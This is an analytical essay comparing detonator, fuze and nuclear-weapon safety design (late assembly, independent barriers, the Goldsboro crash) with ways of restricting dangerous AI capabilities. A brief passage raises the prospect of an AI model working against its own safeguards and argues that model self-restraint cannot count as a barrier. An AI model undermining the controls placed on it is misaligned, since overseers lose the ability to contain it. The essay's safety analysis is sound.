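# Detonator safety design as a model for the staged release of powerful AI capabilities

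## What is late assembly, and what would it mean for an AI model?

Late assembly is a safety principle from the design of explosive devices. Some components are dangerous only in combination, so engineers keep them apart during storage, transport and handling, and join them just before use. The principle is old in ordinary munitions, and the earliest nuclear weapons relied on a version of it. Developers of artificial intelligence now have a similar problem, because their models have skills that they want only some people to be able to use. It is much less clear whether late assembly would also work for software.

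Nuclear weapons and powerful AI capabilities both need to be ready for use at short notice, yet do nothing by accident or in the wrong hands. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's public handbook on nuclear weapons, says a weapon must always detonate on its target when the President has authorised it, and never anywhere else or for any other reason. These requirements conflict. A weapon with no safeguards would be very likely to detonate when authorised, but the simplest way to prevent every other detonation is to build no weapon at all. When civilian officials proposed locks for American nuclear weapons in the 1960s, the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that no single device could improve both safety and readiness. AI developers face a milder form of this conflict. A model that refuses every question about computer security won't help attackers, but it also won't help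 the people who repair the software.

### The detonator and the main charge

The main charge is the large quantity of explosive that breaks rock in a quarry or bursts a shell. It is usually designed to be hard to set off because people have to store and transport it, and sometimes drop it. It needs a sharp shock to fire, which comes from a detonator, a small quantity of much more sensitive explosive. If the detonator alone isn't enough, an intermediate charge called a booster passes on the shock. The whole sequence is called the explosive train.

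A knock or heat may set off a detonator, which on its own can blow off someone's hand but won't bring down a building. The main charge could bring down the building, but a knock normally won't set it off. When the two are in contact, the combination is as sensitive as the detonator and as powerful as the main charge.

An example with invented numbers shows how much separation reduces risk. Suppose a detonator has a one in a thousand chance of going off by accident in a year and does one unit of damage, while the main charge has a one in a million chance and does ten thousand units. If the two are kept apart, the expected damage is 0.001 + 0.01, or 0.011 units a year. If they are joined, they go off together about once in a thousand years and do ten thousand units of damage, or roughly 10 units a year. The expected damage is about nine hundred times higher, although only the path between the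 two materials has changed. An engineer who controls that path can therefore make the device much safer for little money.

One way to prevent accidental detonation is to store the detonator separately and insert it by hand. The other is to carry the detonator and main charge in one casing with an interrupter between them, a physical barrier that stops a detonation from reaching the main charge. In a modern shell, the interrupter is part of the fuze, which keeps the shell safe until use and then sets it off. Removing the last barriers is called arming, and armed forces set numerical limits on how often a fuze may arm too early. If the mechanism jams, the shell lands as a dud. Engineers call this design fail-safe because the fault leaves the device unable to function.

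A metal shutter also needs no power supply or alert operator. The Department of Defense distinguishes a nuclear weapon's reliability, which depends on what must work, from its safety, which depends on how things fail and therefore relies mostly on passive measures.

### What an AI model consists of

The kind of AI model at issue is a very large set of numbers, called weights. In training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights using a large body of data to improve the model's output. The result is a file that a computer can copy like any other. Nobody writes the model's skills in by hand, and usually nobody can identify which weights hold a given skill. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller set of data, costs far less than the original training. It can add, sharpen or suppress skills, so two versions of one model may differ in their capability profile, the set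 of things each can do.

Developers distribute models in two main ways. The weights of a hosted model stay on the developer's computers, and users send requests to it. The developer can refuse or record those requests, or cut off a customer. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and fine-tune it, and the developer cannot recall the downloaded copies.

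On its own, a language model only produces text. Tools such as a web browser, permission to run code, and a network connection turn that text into action, making the model an agent that can carry out a task over many steps.

Many of the skills that worry developers are dual use. A model that can find a flaw in a program can help both the maintainer who wants to fix it and the intruder who wants to exploit it. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) makes the same point about biology, where one model may help design both drugs and pathogens. Deleting such a skill would also remove its beneficial uses. The companies' access programmes, which open such skills to vetted users first, are an attempt to preserve those uses.

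Late assembly for an AI model would mean keeping an ingredient of a dangerous capability out of the model, or out of its reach, until an authorised person needs it. No ingredient corresponds neatly to a detonator, because the model file isn't divided into a sensitive part and a powerful part. The closest candidates are a narrow body of dangerous knowledge, which does harm only when a broadly skilled model can apply it, and the tools that let a model use its skills in the outside world. Late assembly requires an ingredient that the dangerous capability can't work without and that can be separated cleanly from everything else. The chemistry of explosives provides one, but whether AI models have one must be tested by experiment.

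### Four places for a barrier

A developer who wants to restrict a capability can put the barrier in one of four places, or in several at once.

| Where the barrier sits | What it does | Nearest counterpart in a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| In training | The model never learns the capability, or learns it in a separate part that can stay behind | Physical separation |
| Inside the weights | The capability is present, but the model shows it only on receiving the right key | A lock |
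| In the service | The developer's computers check who is asking, and for what | A guard at the storehouse |
| In the surroundings | The model has no tools or network connection with which to act | Separation if the connection does not exist; a lock if software merely withholds it |

To see how separation differs from a lock, suppose a thief steals the object and has unlimited time to work on it. If the detonator was in another building, the thief has a heavy and rather inert block, whereas stealing a locked device gives the thief a complete device and a lock to defeat. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States might bind itself against striking rivals first, cites the best-known example of such a lock, the permissive action link. States fit these locks to complete nuclear weapons so that nobody can fire them without authorisation.

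By this test, only the first row of the table is full separation. A thief who copies a model that never learned a skill has nothing to unlock, though he may try to teach it the skill by fine-tuning, much as someone who steals a main charge can look for another detonator. Guards like the one in the third row are also used outside weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which proposes national policy for very powerful AI, points to companies that synthesise DNA to order and screen their customers to keep anyone from buying the makings of a pathogen. Even a very good guard controls access only to what its owner still holds. It has no effect on a copy of the weights on somebody else's computer, and neither do the developer's limits on tools and networks.

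*From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) argues from the history of nuclear reactors that the barrier belongs in training. Engineers added safety devices to early reactors to control their inherent weaknesses. This generally worked until exceptional circumstances defeated the devices, as at Chernobyl in 1986, and designers turned to reactors that were inherently safe. The paper calls for the same change in AI, away from repairing finished models. But its remedy is the opposite of the detonator principle. It would entangle a model's values with its intelligence so thoroughly that nobody could separate them, whereas the detonator principle requires a dangerous part that can be removed. Both approaches build a barrier during training, and a developer might want both. However, if the parts of a trained model turn out to be easy to separate, that would help the detonator approach and probably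 make it harder to entangle values with intelligence.

### Accident and misuse

The pin in a hand grenade makes it fairly safe to carry by protecting against accidents, but it doesn't prevent misuse, because anyone who can pull the pin can use the grenade. A padlock on the crate slows a thief but doesn't protect against accidents such as a fire.

Weapons engineers have long worried about both accidents and misuse. In October 1961 the corporation that ran Sandia, one of the American weapons laboratories, reported on the safety and control of a new generation of nuclear weapons, many of them on high alert. According to the National Security Archive, its concerns included equipment malfunctions, failures caused by the environment, accidental human actions and deliberate unauthorised use. The first three are accidents and the last is misuse. The Department of Defense still treats the two largely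 separately. Detonation safety covers accidental and inadvertent causes and relies on the design of the weapon. Security covers theft, sabotage and unauthorised use, and relies a good deal on guards, staff vetting and a rule that nobody approaches a weapon alone. The two categories overlap, since the department's broadest definition of weapon safety includes unauthorised acts.

Accidents and misuse call for different evidence. Designers can choose an enabling signal unlike anything that lightning or static electricity produces and then estimate how rarely it would occur by chance, but that estimate does not apply to a person who has obtained the signal. Unlike lightning, an intruder looks for the easiest way in and, if it fails, tries another. A very low failure rate against accidents may therefore be almost no evidence of safety against misuse.

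For an AI model, an accident might be an agent taking a task beyond the system it was meant to work on. Misuse is a person asking for help to break into a hospital's computers. Vetting users addresses misuse but not accidents, because an honest customer's agent can still make mistakes. Cutting the network connection helps with accidents but helps less with misuse, because a person can read the model's advice and carry out the attack himself. Leaving hacking skills out of the model addresses both, but then defenders can't use those skills either.

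The pair also does not cover the possibility that an AI model might work against its own safeguards. In a 2025 essay for the Modern War Institute, the defence analyst Iskander Rehman observes that nuclear security ultimately depends on controlling people, through chains of command, locks and treaties. AI safety may also have to control a system that could outwit its makers. Even the doomsday machines imagined during the Cold War were crude objects with no will of their own. Fuze designers have never had to allow for a detonator that tries to open the shutter from inside the shell.

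### Earlier comparisons, and the main doubt

Others have compared AI models with weapons, mostly without saying much about how the weapons are built. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to doing so. It opens with the B-52 bomber that broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961 and released two nuclear bombs. One of the bombs had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the break-up of the aircraft made two more ineffective, and the last one held. From this and from reactor safety, the paper draws the rule that nobody should rely on a single layer of defence, however robust. It argues that the rule suits any technology that is complex, does great damage when it fails, and is exposed to events that are hard to foresee. AI fits that description well enough. The paper bases its detailed proposals,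 however, on cybersecurity, which has had to deal with software and intelligent opponents from the start.

Most of the literature concerns governments and treaties. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field and sorts them by problem: the early control of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. No category is devoted to weapon engineering. The subject appears indirectly in Jeffrey Ding's study of when rival states share safety technology, which considers "permissive action links for AI" that they might one day share. Ding found that sharing more complex technology requires more trust, because each side risks giving away secrets along with the help.

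Critics of these comparisons point out, among other differences, that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private companies build it, and that people disagree about its dangers in a way that they did not after Hiroshima. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which reports on a roundtable of more than 60 specialists, called the analogy "informative and incomplete". In a paper written for that meeting, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment explains why computing power is a poor stand-in for uranium and plutonium. Inspectors can use physics to estimate in advance roughly how much material matters for a bomb, but nobody can give an equivalent figure for computing power, because data and training methods also matter so much. This is a serious objection to treaties modelled on nuclear inspection, but a weaker one to comparing safety devices,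 since that comparison does not depend on measuring stocks of material.

A bigger problem for the analogy is that models are easy to copy. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* points out that fission needs rare materials and complex facilities, while models spread cheaply once their weights are out. Hatz reports a similar reservation from researchers who want to govern AI through its computer chips, who note that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Every safeguard in a munition is designed on the assumption that the object is in one place and that a second one costs about as much to make as the first.

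Hatz still defends the analogy, arguing that much of its use does not depend on close likeness. It can supply precise vocabulary, and learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful. The degree of likeness may also vary between models. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, concluded that governance modelled on nuclear policy may suit AI that could do serious and widespread harm, is expensive to obtain and run, and depends on physical equipment that authorities can watch and restrict. A powerful model hosted in a few large data centres could meet those conditions, but it might stop meeting them once its weights became public, at least if ordinary hardware could run it.

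## How does a munition fuze stay safe until it is armed?

*Naval Ordnance and Gunnery, Volume 1*, an older US Navy textbook, lists safety first among its requirements for a fuze. The fuze must not arm when someone drops or jolts it, and it must stay safe inside the gun and for some distance beyond it. The requirement to set off the explosive comes after these.

In the United States, the design rules are in a military standard, MIL-STD-1316. The current version is the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F* (2017), which *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F Notice 1* (2023) confirmed was still valid. The standard covers the fuze from the factory until the munition is a safe distance from the people who fired it. Fowler's *Safety and Arming Device Design Principles* (1999), a summary of 30 years of fuze design at a US Navy laboratory, notes that the standard does not cover how well the weapon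 works.

### From one safety mechanism to two

Most of the safety requirements "have been paid for with the lives of soldiers and civilians", according to *Proving Fuze Safety*, a US Army briefing (Redington, 2024). Fuzes of the First World War and earlier mostly relied on one safety mechanism and typically had no barrier between the detonator and the rest of the explosive train. Warheads were prone to going off by accident.

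The Evening Post's *An Echo of Loos* (1916) reported that in August 1916 the British war minister, David Lloyd George, said shells had burst early so often at the Battle of Loos that gunners had to stop firing high explosive. He added that the number of early bursts was now negligible. He was talking about the quality of munitions in general, so careless manufacture may have been as much to blame as fuze design. Designers were also adding barriers during these years. A later model of the British No. 106 fuze, which the army used in volume from 1917, had a safety shutter that an early model lacked.

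The requirement that a fuze detect two independent environments before it arms dates from the Second World War. An environment is a physical condition that the fuze can sense, such as the acceleration of a launch. A fuze that relies on a single condition can arm whenever an accident produces that condition. A hard fall can briefly produce an acceleration like that of a launch, but it is much less likely to also produce a second, different condition.

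The Navy issued a standard in 1967 and the Army issued another in 1969. The Department of Defense's *Fuze, design safety, criteria for* (1970) replaced both as a common standard.

### What the standard requires

The preceding version, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1316E*, already contained the central criteria. Revision F clarified them and added more on electronics and software, according to its foreword, as reproduced in *Take the Fuze Safety Design Quiz, Part I* (Lalbahadur, 2018).

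A fuze must have at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent unintended arming on its own. The Department of Defense requires different environmental conditions to release them, and tells designers to avoid using conditions that the fuze might meet before launch. At least one feature must stay locked until it senses a condition that occurs after the munition has started to move or has left the launcher. Initiating the launch can count as one of these conditions, but only if it irreversibly commits the munition to launch.

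Launch acceleration, where it is strong enough, is a nearly ideal arming stimulus because nothing else a missile undergoes resembles it. The fuze can also sense it directly, without a signal from elsewhere in the weapon. Fowler reports that the Navy had fielded more than 175,000 devices from one family that uses this stimulus since 1957, without a safety failure. Bombs encounter fewer distinctive conditions after release, so their safety systems tend to be more complicated.

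Two safety features are independent, according to Janow's *An Overview Of The U.S. Army Fuze Safety Review Board (AFSRB)*, if each still works when the other fails or is subverted. A feature that senses velocity and one that senses acceleration are not independent, because the two conditions arise together. The second feature also can't be merely "a lock on a lock". Similarly, a password and a security code are one barrier if anyone who controls the owner's email account can reset both.

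After launch, an arming delay keeps the fuze safe until the munition has travelled far enough. The Army's reviewers define that distance as the point at which the launch crew has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being hit by a fragment with a 50% chance of breaking bare skin. Janow describes newer munitions whose targets may be closer than the safe distance, so designers have to balance the risk to the crew against the need to hit the target.

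The standard also forbids any single-point failure up to and including the moment when arming begins. It can't forbid them altogether after that, because arming removes barriers, and just before the end only one may be left. Designers must therefore keep the period of exposure to single-point failures as short as possible and confine it to the last part of the arming delay.

Finally, the fuze has to fail safe. It must not arm or fire early even if all its electrical safety features fail in any way that engineers consider credible. An electrically fired fuze must also lose its firing energy after a failure, so that it does not stay dangerous to whoever finds it. The Department of Defense originally allowed 30 minutes for this. *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (Janow, 2012) describes the plan to replace that limit with a time "as short as practical".

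Fail-safe design makes a fuze somewhat less reliable. Fowler gives the usual targets for a device of this kind as no more than one safety failure in a million and a reliability of up to 99.5 percent. Among a million munitions, a fuze that just met both targets could produce 5,000 duds and one accidental arming. However, if a fuze senses the wrong conditions after launch and stays safe, Fowler counts the munition as a dud but says that the fuze worked correctly.

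### How often a fuze may fail

The standard sets separate limits for arming too early and for functioning too early, which means actually firing. Redington gives these figures for launched munitions:

| Period | Highest accepted chance of arming | Highest accepted chance of functioning |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before leaving the launch tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
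| Before safe separation | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

The limits on arming become looser as the munition moves away from the crew. A shell may spend twenty years in storage and travel in a truck with hundreds of others, but only a fraction of a second in the gun. The limit on functioning stays at one in a million until the shell has left the gun, because an explosion inside it would kill the crew. If a design exactly met both limits at that stage, at most one in a hundred of the fuzes that armed in the gun could also go off there.

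A failure rate of one in a million is too low to check by simple trial. Testers would need about three million trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below that level. The Navy's 175,000 devices had no failures, but if each counts as one trial, that record gives the same confidence only that the rate is below about 17 in a million.

Engineers therefore test each safety feature separately. Establishing a failure rate of one in 1,000 at the same confidence takes only about 3,000 trials without a failure, and two features that each achieve that rate should fail together once in a million. Fowler gives this as one reason for requiring two features. As long as the features really are independent, having two makes the fuze safer and the safety claim possible to test.

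### When a fuze counts as armed

A shutter opens gradually, so engineers need to decide at what point a partly open one no longer gives enough protection. The Department of Defense counts a fuze with an interrupter as armed once the interrupter fails to stop the detonation in at least 0.5 percent of cases, at a confidence level of 95 percent. Revision F keeps this wording.

Suppose a shutter has slipped slightly, so the detonator would now set off the next charge once in every 200 firings. The fuze would be nearly useless in a weapon, but it still counts as armed because the definition depends only on how likely the explosion is to get past the barrier. Fowler adds that accidental arming is a safety failure in itself, even if nothing explodes.

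The threshold also has to be measurable. If testers kept the shutter in one position, they would need to fire about 600 detonators with nothing getting through to be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.5 percent of detonations would pass the shutter. Where the barrier moves away gradually, the Department of Defense requires a progressive test that relates the barrier's position to its effectiveness, so that engineers know how far it can move before it stops working.

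An AI developer could borrow the idea by treating a restricted capability as released once a small, stated share of attempts get past the safeguards, long before the model can reliably help an attacker. The number itself would be harder to carry over, because a detonator fires once, whereas a user can ask again. If 0.5 percent of attempts got through, a user who made 200 independent attempts would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

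### Why two features must fail separately

Fuze engineers calculate the overall chance of a safety failure with a fault tree, a diagram showing which combinations of individual faults would cause an accident. If an accident requires two independent faults, they multiply the probabilities. When either fault would be enough, they add the probabilities and subtract the chance that both occur, which would otherwise be counted twice.

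Take two safety features that each fail once in 1,000. If they are independent, the chance that both fail is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

Now add a common cause, such as extreme heat, that defeats both features together once in 10,000. The system fails if the two features happen to fail separately or if the common cause occurs. For two independent events with probabilities A and B, the chance that at least one occurs is A + B − AB. Here that gives

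0.000001 + 0.0001 − 0.0000000001 = 0.0001009999,

or about 1.01 in 10,000. The system is roughly a hundred times less safe than it was on the assumption of independence, although neither feature has got any worse by itself.

If engineers made each feature ten times more reliable, the chance of both failing independently would fall to one in a hundred million, but the total chance of failure would still be about one in 10,000 because the same heat could still defeat both. Adding a third feature would not help if the heat defeated it too. To lower the total substantially, engineers must make the common cause rarer or protect at least one feature from it.

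The correction in the formula prevents double counting, which Redington illustrates with coins. If two people each toss a coin, adding their chances of heads gives a 100 percent chance that at least one of them gets heads, and with three people the sum is 150 percent. The exact formula gives 75 percent for two people. Redington's arithmetic is correct, but he calls this an "exclusive or" when it is an inclusive "or", which includes the case where both coins land heads and counts it once. An exclusive "or" would leave that case out and give 50 percent.

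A shared cause of failure is often hard to see on a diagram. Fowler gives the example of two mechanical locks that depend on the same housing. In another case, a fuze receives signals from two apparently separate environments, but both arrive in the same electrical form, so one stray signal can imitate both. He considers several failures from one cause to be as bad as a single-point failure. The older version of the standard called these common-mode failures. Janow explains that revision F would distinguish failures with the same cause from failures of the same kind, since one burst of heat may break two parts in different ways.

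A fault tree is also only as good as the numbers and connections that people put into it. Redington warns that an analysis that depends on probabilities below one in a trillion has missed the point. In his experience, most unexpected failures involve human factors, and all of them involve interactions that nobody had thought of. He traces the early end of a space shuttle mission in 1997 to a technician who had not followed an instruction to cut some strings with scissors. A fuel cell failed, moisture built up in the cabin, and one of the three guidance units that the flight rules required stopped working. An analyst is unlikely to have included that sequence in a fault tree beforehand.

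### What analysts assume about software

Metal parts break more or less at random, so testing a sample gives a fair idea of how often the rest will break. But a software error is present in every copy and appears whenever the program receives the input that triggers it, which tests may never include. This makes it difficult to estimate a credible failure rate for software.

Redington describes a crude way around the problem, which is to assume that the software will fail. Guidance from the Army's review board treats software and processor logic as adding failure probabilities "on the order of 100%". This is a worst-case assumption, not an estimate of how often the software fails, and it lets an analyst stop examining everything that feeds into the software. It is acceptable only if a separate barrier with a low failure rate lies between the software and the explosion. If software controls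 the trigger and the barrier fails once in a million, the combined probability is 1 × 1/1,000,000, and the design still meets the limit.

The shortcut is unavailable when a program directly controls or removes a safety feature. The Department of Defense then requires detailed analysis and testing to rule out design weaknesses and credible failures. Janow advises designers to limit such software and, if a fuze needs more than one logic device, to try to make only one of them critical to safety.

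Hughes (2011), in *Evolving Requirements for the Use of Logic Devices*, sets out rules for fuzes with safety features controlled by electronic logic. Designers must use the simplest device that can practically do the job, and it must not be reprogrammable. If logic controls every safety feature, at least two of the features must use dissimilar devices, because identical ones could share a fault. The logic for each feature must be physically and functionally separate from the rest. Power should reach the logic as late as practical, since an electronic safety device is safe without power.

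Another of Hughes's rules requires designers to disclose, document and assess every function available in a device, including those the fuze doesn't use. AI developers couldn't do this for a large model, because they can't list everything it can do. A fuze analyst would therefore have good reason not to count a model's self-restraint as a safeguard, and to ask what separate barrier remains if that restraint fails.

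### Fuzes without a physical barrier

Some modern fuzes have no interrupter, which the Department of Defense attributes to advances in electronics and in the components that start a detonation. These fuzes contain only explosives insensitive enough to sit next to the main charge, and they need a special electrical pulse to start the detonation. Because there is no sensitive explosive to keep apart from the main charge, the engineer controls the energy for that pulse instead.

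The authorities were slow to accept the change. The Navy's 1967 standard banned such designs even when they used approved explosives, according to the history in Janow. The 1970 version allowed one type under strict conditions. In 1977 the standard stated that future weapons might need designs of this kind, but that the basic safety requirements for them did not yet exist. General requirements came only in 1984.

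The definition of "armed" depends on the fuze's design. The Department of Defense counts a fuze without a shutter as armed when the energy available to its initiator, the part that starts the detonation, reaches the highest level at which the initiator should still not fire. With or without a shutter, a fuze counts as armed well before it would work reliably.

Designers can control a fuze's firing energy in one of two ways. The fuze can collect all of it from the conditions of flight, starting as late as operations permit, so that it has none to release while in storage. If the fuze holds some of the energy before launch, the Department of Defense requires at least two independent interruptions in the energy's path, each controlled by its own independent safety feature. The fuze must also be unable to arm if any of those interruptions is missing or broken.

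The first method is still a form of late assembly, but the part added late is energy rather than the detonator. The second is closer to a lock, because everything the explosion needs is already inside the casing. That may be why it attracts more demands for independence. The plan for revision F that Janow described went further. It required at least three interruptions under at least two safety features, with at least two separate logic devices to control them, and the interruptions could not all be of the same type. By 2015, Lalbahadur's *US and NATO Fuzing Related Standards* listed the three switches as mandatory under the coming revision. Nuclear weapons, which also could not use late assembly, have their own safety devices.

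Expert judgement fills some of the gaps in these rules. For example, the initiator must not respond to any voltage below a fixed threshold, which Janow believes was the lowest figure that everyone present could agree to. He also saw no compelling reason to change it, since a threshold is less useful if it moves.

### Why detonators have their own storehouse

Civil explosives rarely have anything as elaborate as a military fuze, and US law relies instead on keeping detonators away from other explosives. *Quantity and storage restrictions*, from ATF, the federal agency that regulates explosives, prohibits storing detonators in the same magazine (storehouse) as other explosive materials. It makes exceptions for accessories such as igniters and delay devices, which may be stored with detonators in certain types of magazine. MSHA's rule for surface mines, *Separation of stored explosive material*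 (1993), has no exceptions for detonators.

Besides guarding against accidents, the rule gives some protection against theft, because a thief who wants both parts has to break in twice or find the missing one elsewhere. This protection is weaker if the two magazines share a site or a keyholder, and the rule doesn't prohibit either. An employee with both keys is a common cause of failure, like the heat that defeats two safety features. Separation also has to end when work begins, because a blasting crew needs both parts at the same place on the same day. ATF's *Explosives Storage Requirements* says that explosives must be in locked magazines except in situations such as manufacture, transport and use.

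Other rules help owners to notice a theft. ATF's *Storage within types 1, 2, 3, and 4 magazines* requires them to store their stocks so that an inspector can easily count them. The 2013 edition of the regulations, hosted by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2015), also requires them to inspect their magazines at least every seven days. A thorough inspection should therefore reveal a missing case of detonators within a week, perhaps before the thief has found a main charge. A similar count would not reveal that someone had copied a model's weights, because the original file would still be there.

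## Why did nuclear weapons give up late assembly, and what replaced it?

Designers of fuzes for ordinary munitions started with few barriers and added more, while nuclear weapons developed in the opposite direction. The first American nuclear weapons had their essential parts kept apart, but by the late 1950s designers were sealing everything permanently into one casing. Nuclear weapons are the fullest historical test of late assembly because the same laboratories built them first with it and then without it.

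### A bomb without its capsule

A nuclear weapon uses conventional explosive to start a reaction in fissile material (uranium or plutonium). In early models this material came in a removable capsule, which crews stored away from the bomb. Without the capsule, a crash or fire could still set off the conventional explosive, but it couldn't cause a nuclear explosion. Keeping back the fissile material, which supplied nearly all the energy, works just as well as keeping back the small, sensitive part, as engineers do in a shell.

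*The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) calls late assembly the ultimate in detonation safety, because the weapon "did not physically exist" until someone assembled it. It gives the example of a bomber that crashed near Albuquerque, New Mexico, in 1950 with a nuclear bomb aboard. There was no danger of a nuclear detonation because the nuclear material was separate from the bomb body. According to Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, the United States had five nuclear weapon accidents that year, none of which could have caused a nuclear explosion.

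The most detailed account is *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), by an engineer who spent about three decades on the problem, mostly at Sandia. It describes control of the capsule as "absolute, not probabilistic" in every conceivable situation except deliberate, unauthorised human action. Even a rogue officer would have had to get the capsule from a civilian, because the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear materials, kept its own custodian at the storage sites. This custodian was a junior official working as a guest on a military base. In principle, only an order from the President to the commission's chairman would release the capsules. Keeping the capsules in civilian custody therefore dealt with misuse as well as accidents.

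Late assembly did nothing about the danger from the conventional explosive. As an army officer in 1952 and 1953, Stevens saw a training exercise in which a technician noticed an abnormal reading and took the step that was supposed to make the weapon safe, but it fired the detonators. The training model contained no explosive, but a real weapon held hundreds of pounds of it, enough to kill the crew. Stevens also reports later calculations that some bombs of a model introduced in 1949 were, once assembled, much more likely to produce a nuclear explosion in an accident than today's rules allow, so nearly all their nuclear safety came from being kept unassembled.

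### Why the capsule moved inside

After take-off, the crew spent about 30 minutes in the bomb bay inserting the capsule into the 1949 model. The weapon's batteries also needed charging beforehand and then lasted less than a month. The armed forces accepted this because they expected a long warning before any attack.

Weapon designers gave up late assembly gradually. They first built machinery that could insert the capsule of fissile material in flight, so the capsule travelled in the same casing as the explosive. Stevens considers this arrangement very safe but no longer absolutely safe, and the safety margin shrank as weapons came to hold more fissile material. Sealed weapons arrived in the late 1950s. Their fissile material was enclosed within the explosive at the factory, so there was no longer a separate capsule to insert.

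Plummer and Greenwood attribute the change to the growing risk of an unannounced first strike, which made it impractical to assemble and deploy weapons in time. Stevens puts more weight on sealed designs' much more efficient use of scarce fissile material. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, adds that sealed weapons needed much less maintenance. Fear of surprise attack may therefore have been only part of the reason, since even a country with plenty of warning would have needed more fissile material and more maintenance to keep its weapons unassembled.

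There was also a safety argument for sealing. A removable capsule required skilled people to open the weapon, and they could make mistakes. Carl Carlson, who wrote Sandia's 1959 study of the problem, wanted to give people fewer opportunities to handle critical parts. He favoured a "wooden bomb", so called because it would need hardly more care than a piece of wood.

The Navy insisted longer than the other services on a removable component that the local commander could keep until the weapon was needed. Stevens says the delay this caused eventually became intolerable for missiles carried by the fleet.

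Sealing also made accidents worse even when every safety device worked. If the conventional explosive in a capsule weapon went off without the capsule, it caused no significant contamination, but in a sealed weapon it could scatter plutonium. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, warned of this in 1958. In 1966, a B-52 collided with its refuelling aircraft over Palomares, Spain. Two bombs scattered radioactive material, though neither produced a nuclear explosion, and Weaver reports that the United States removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation.

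Once safety depended on components rather than on keeping the capsule in another building, managers could also weigh it against a delivery date. In 1954 the Sandia engineer Del Olson told a review meeting that a safety switch for one of the new weapons had development problems. By Stevens's account, the vice president in charge made clear that some loss of safety would be more acceptable than a late weapon. Olson's team fixed the switch in time.

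### The assurances of 1958

Officials were confident that the new weapons were safe. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) includes papers from early 1958 in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of accidental detonation a "negligible factor". They cited safety controls and the four separate mechanisms that had to operate before a weapon could detonate. That August, an officer told President Eisenhower that with proper controls the probability "approaches zero".

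The engineers were less sure. In his study, Carlson described safety as "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages" and held that a useful weapon could never be absolutely safe. But he had trouble estimating the probabilities. Stevens says that when Carlson reviewed earlier accidents, he found too little data, no deep understanding of what had happened, and no channel for informing Sandia of future accidents.

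Weaver describes early military estimates that are hard to reconcile with the assurances. One study put the chance of an accidental detonation at one in ten million for a weapon kept in storage for its whole life. Once crews loaded the weapons onto aircraft, it put the chance of a hydrogen bomb going off at one in five per decade, and it treated the accidental detonation of an atomic bomb as a certainty. No nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident, so the estimate for atomic bombs was probably far too high. But the study did identify how the armed forces kept the weapons as the most important factor.

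Safety devices met resistance because each one might also stop the weapon from working. In the late 1950s Sandia proposed a sensor that would keep a missile warhead safe until it detected the conditions of flight. The Army objected that the sensor might interfere with the Army's own equipment during re-entry. Sandia's engineers changed the sensor to respond to the launch instead, but Stevens says the Army never accepted the need for it.

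### What happened at Goldsboro

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro after its right wing failed, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. The plane was on airborne alert, a programme that kept armed bombers in the air in case of attack. Each bomb had an explosive yield of four megatons, equal to four million tons of TNT (National Security Archive, 2022).

As the aircraft broke apart, it pulled out the pins that held back one bomb's arming sequence, much as a crew would have done over a target. The sequence then continued normally. The bomb's parachute opened, and the bomb reached the ground almost intact. Its arm/safe switch, which the crew controlled from the aircraft, was still set to "safe", and Sandia's investigators concluded that this had prevented a nuclear detonation.

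The other bomb's parachute did not open, so its arming sequence stopped at an earlier stage, and the bomb broke apart when it hit the ground. The impact turned its switch to the "armed" position but also damaged contacts needed for detonation. The National Security Archive at first thought this bomb had come closer to detonating, then corrected its account after hearing from Eric Schlosser, whose book on nuclear accidents had revived interest in the crash. The Air Force dug to 50 feet but failed to recover one part, which contained uranium, and it bought the right to control any further digging there.

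The crash defeated so many barriers because it resembled an attack. A bomb that falls from an aircraft goes through nearly the same conditions whether or not anyone meant to drop it. Sensors triggered by a fall or an opening parachute can distinguish a bomb in flight from one in storage, but they can't detect intent. The switch that held was the only barrier that depended on a decision by the crew. A single accident removed three of the others, though they may have looked independent on paper.

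In a 1969 memo, Sandia safety engineer Parker Jones rejected the view that the system had worked because its last barrier did what its designers intended. He wrote that only "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina* quotes his verdict that the bomb "did not possess adequate safety for the airborne alert role". Weaver reports that in other cases short circuits or human error had already left such switches in the wrong position during flights. Jones has the stronger argument, because a switch that sometimes moves by accident is a poor last barrier even if it holds once.

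Sandia had already designed a modification that would have improved the bombs' response to the crash. According to Stevens, the Air Force had not yet installed it. After the accident, the government withdrew that type of bomb from deployment until the modification was complete.

### Why accidents did not disable the weapons

In the calculations behind the early safety claims, engineers assumed that severe damage would make a weapon harmless. They expected a fire to melt soldered joints and break the circuits, and certain short circuits to turn the weapon into a dud. They built elaborate computer models and fault trees on these assumptions.

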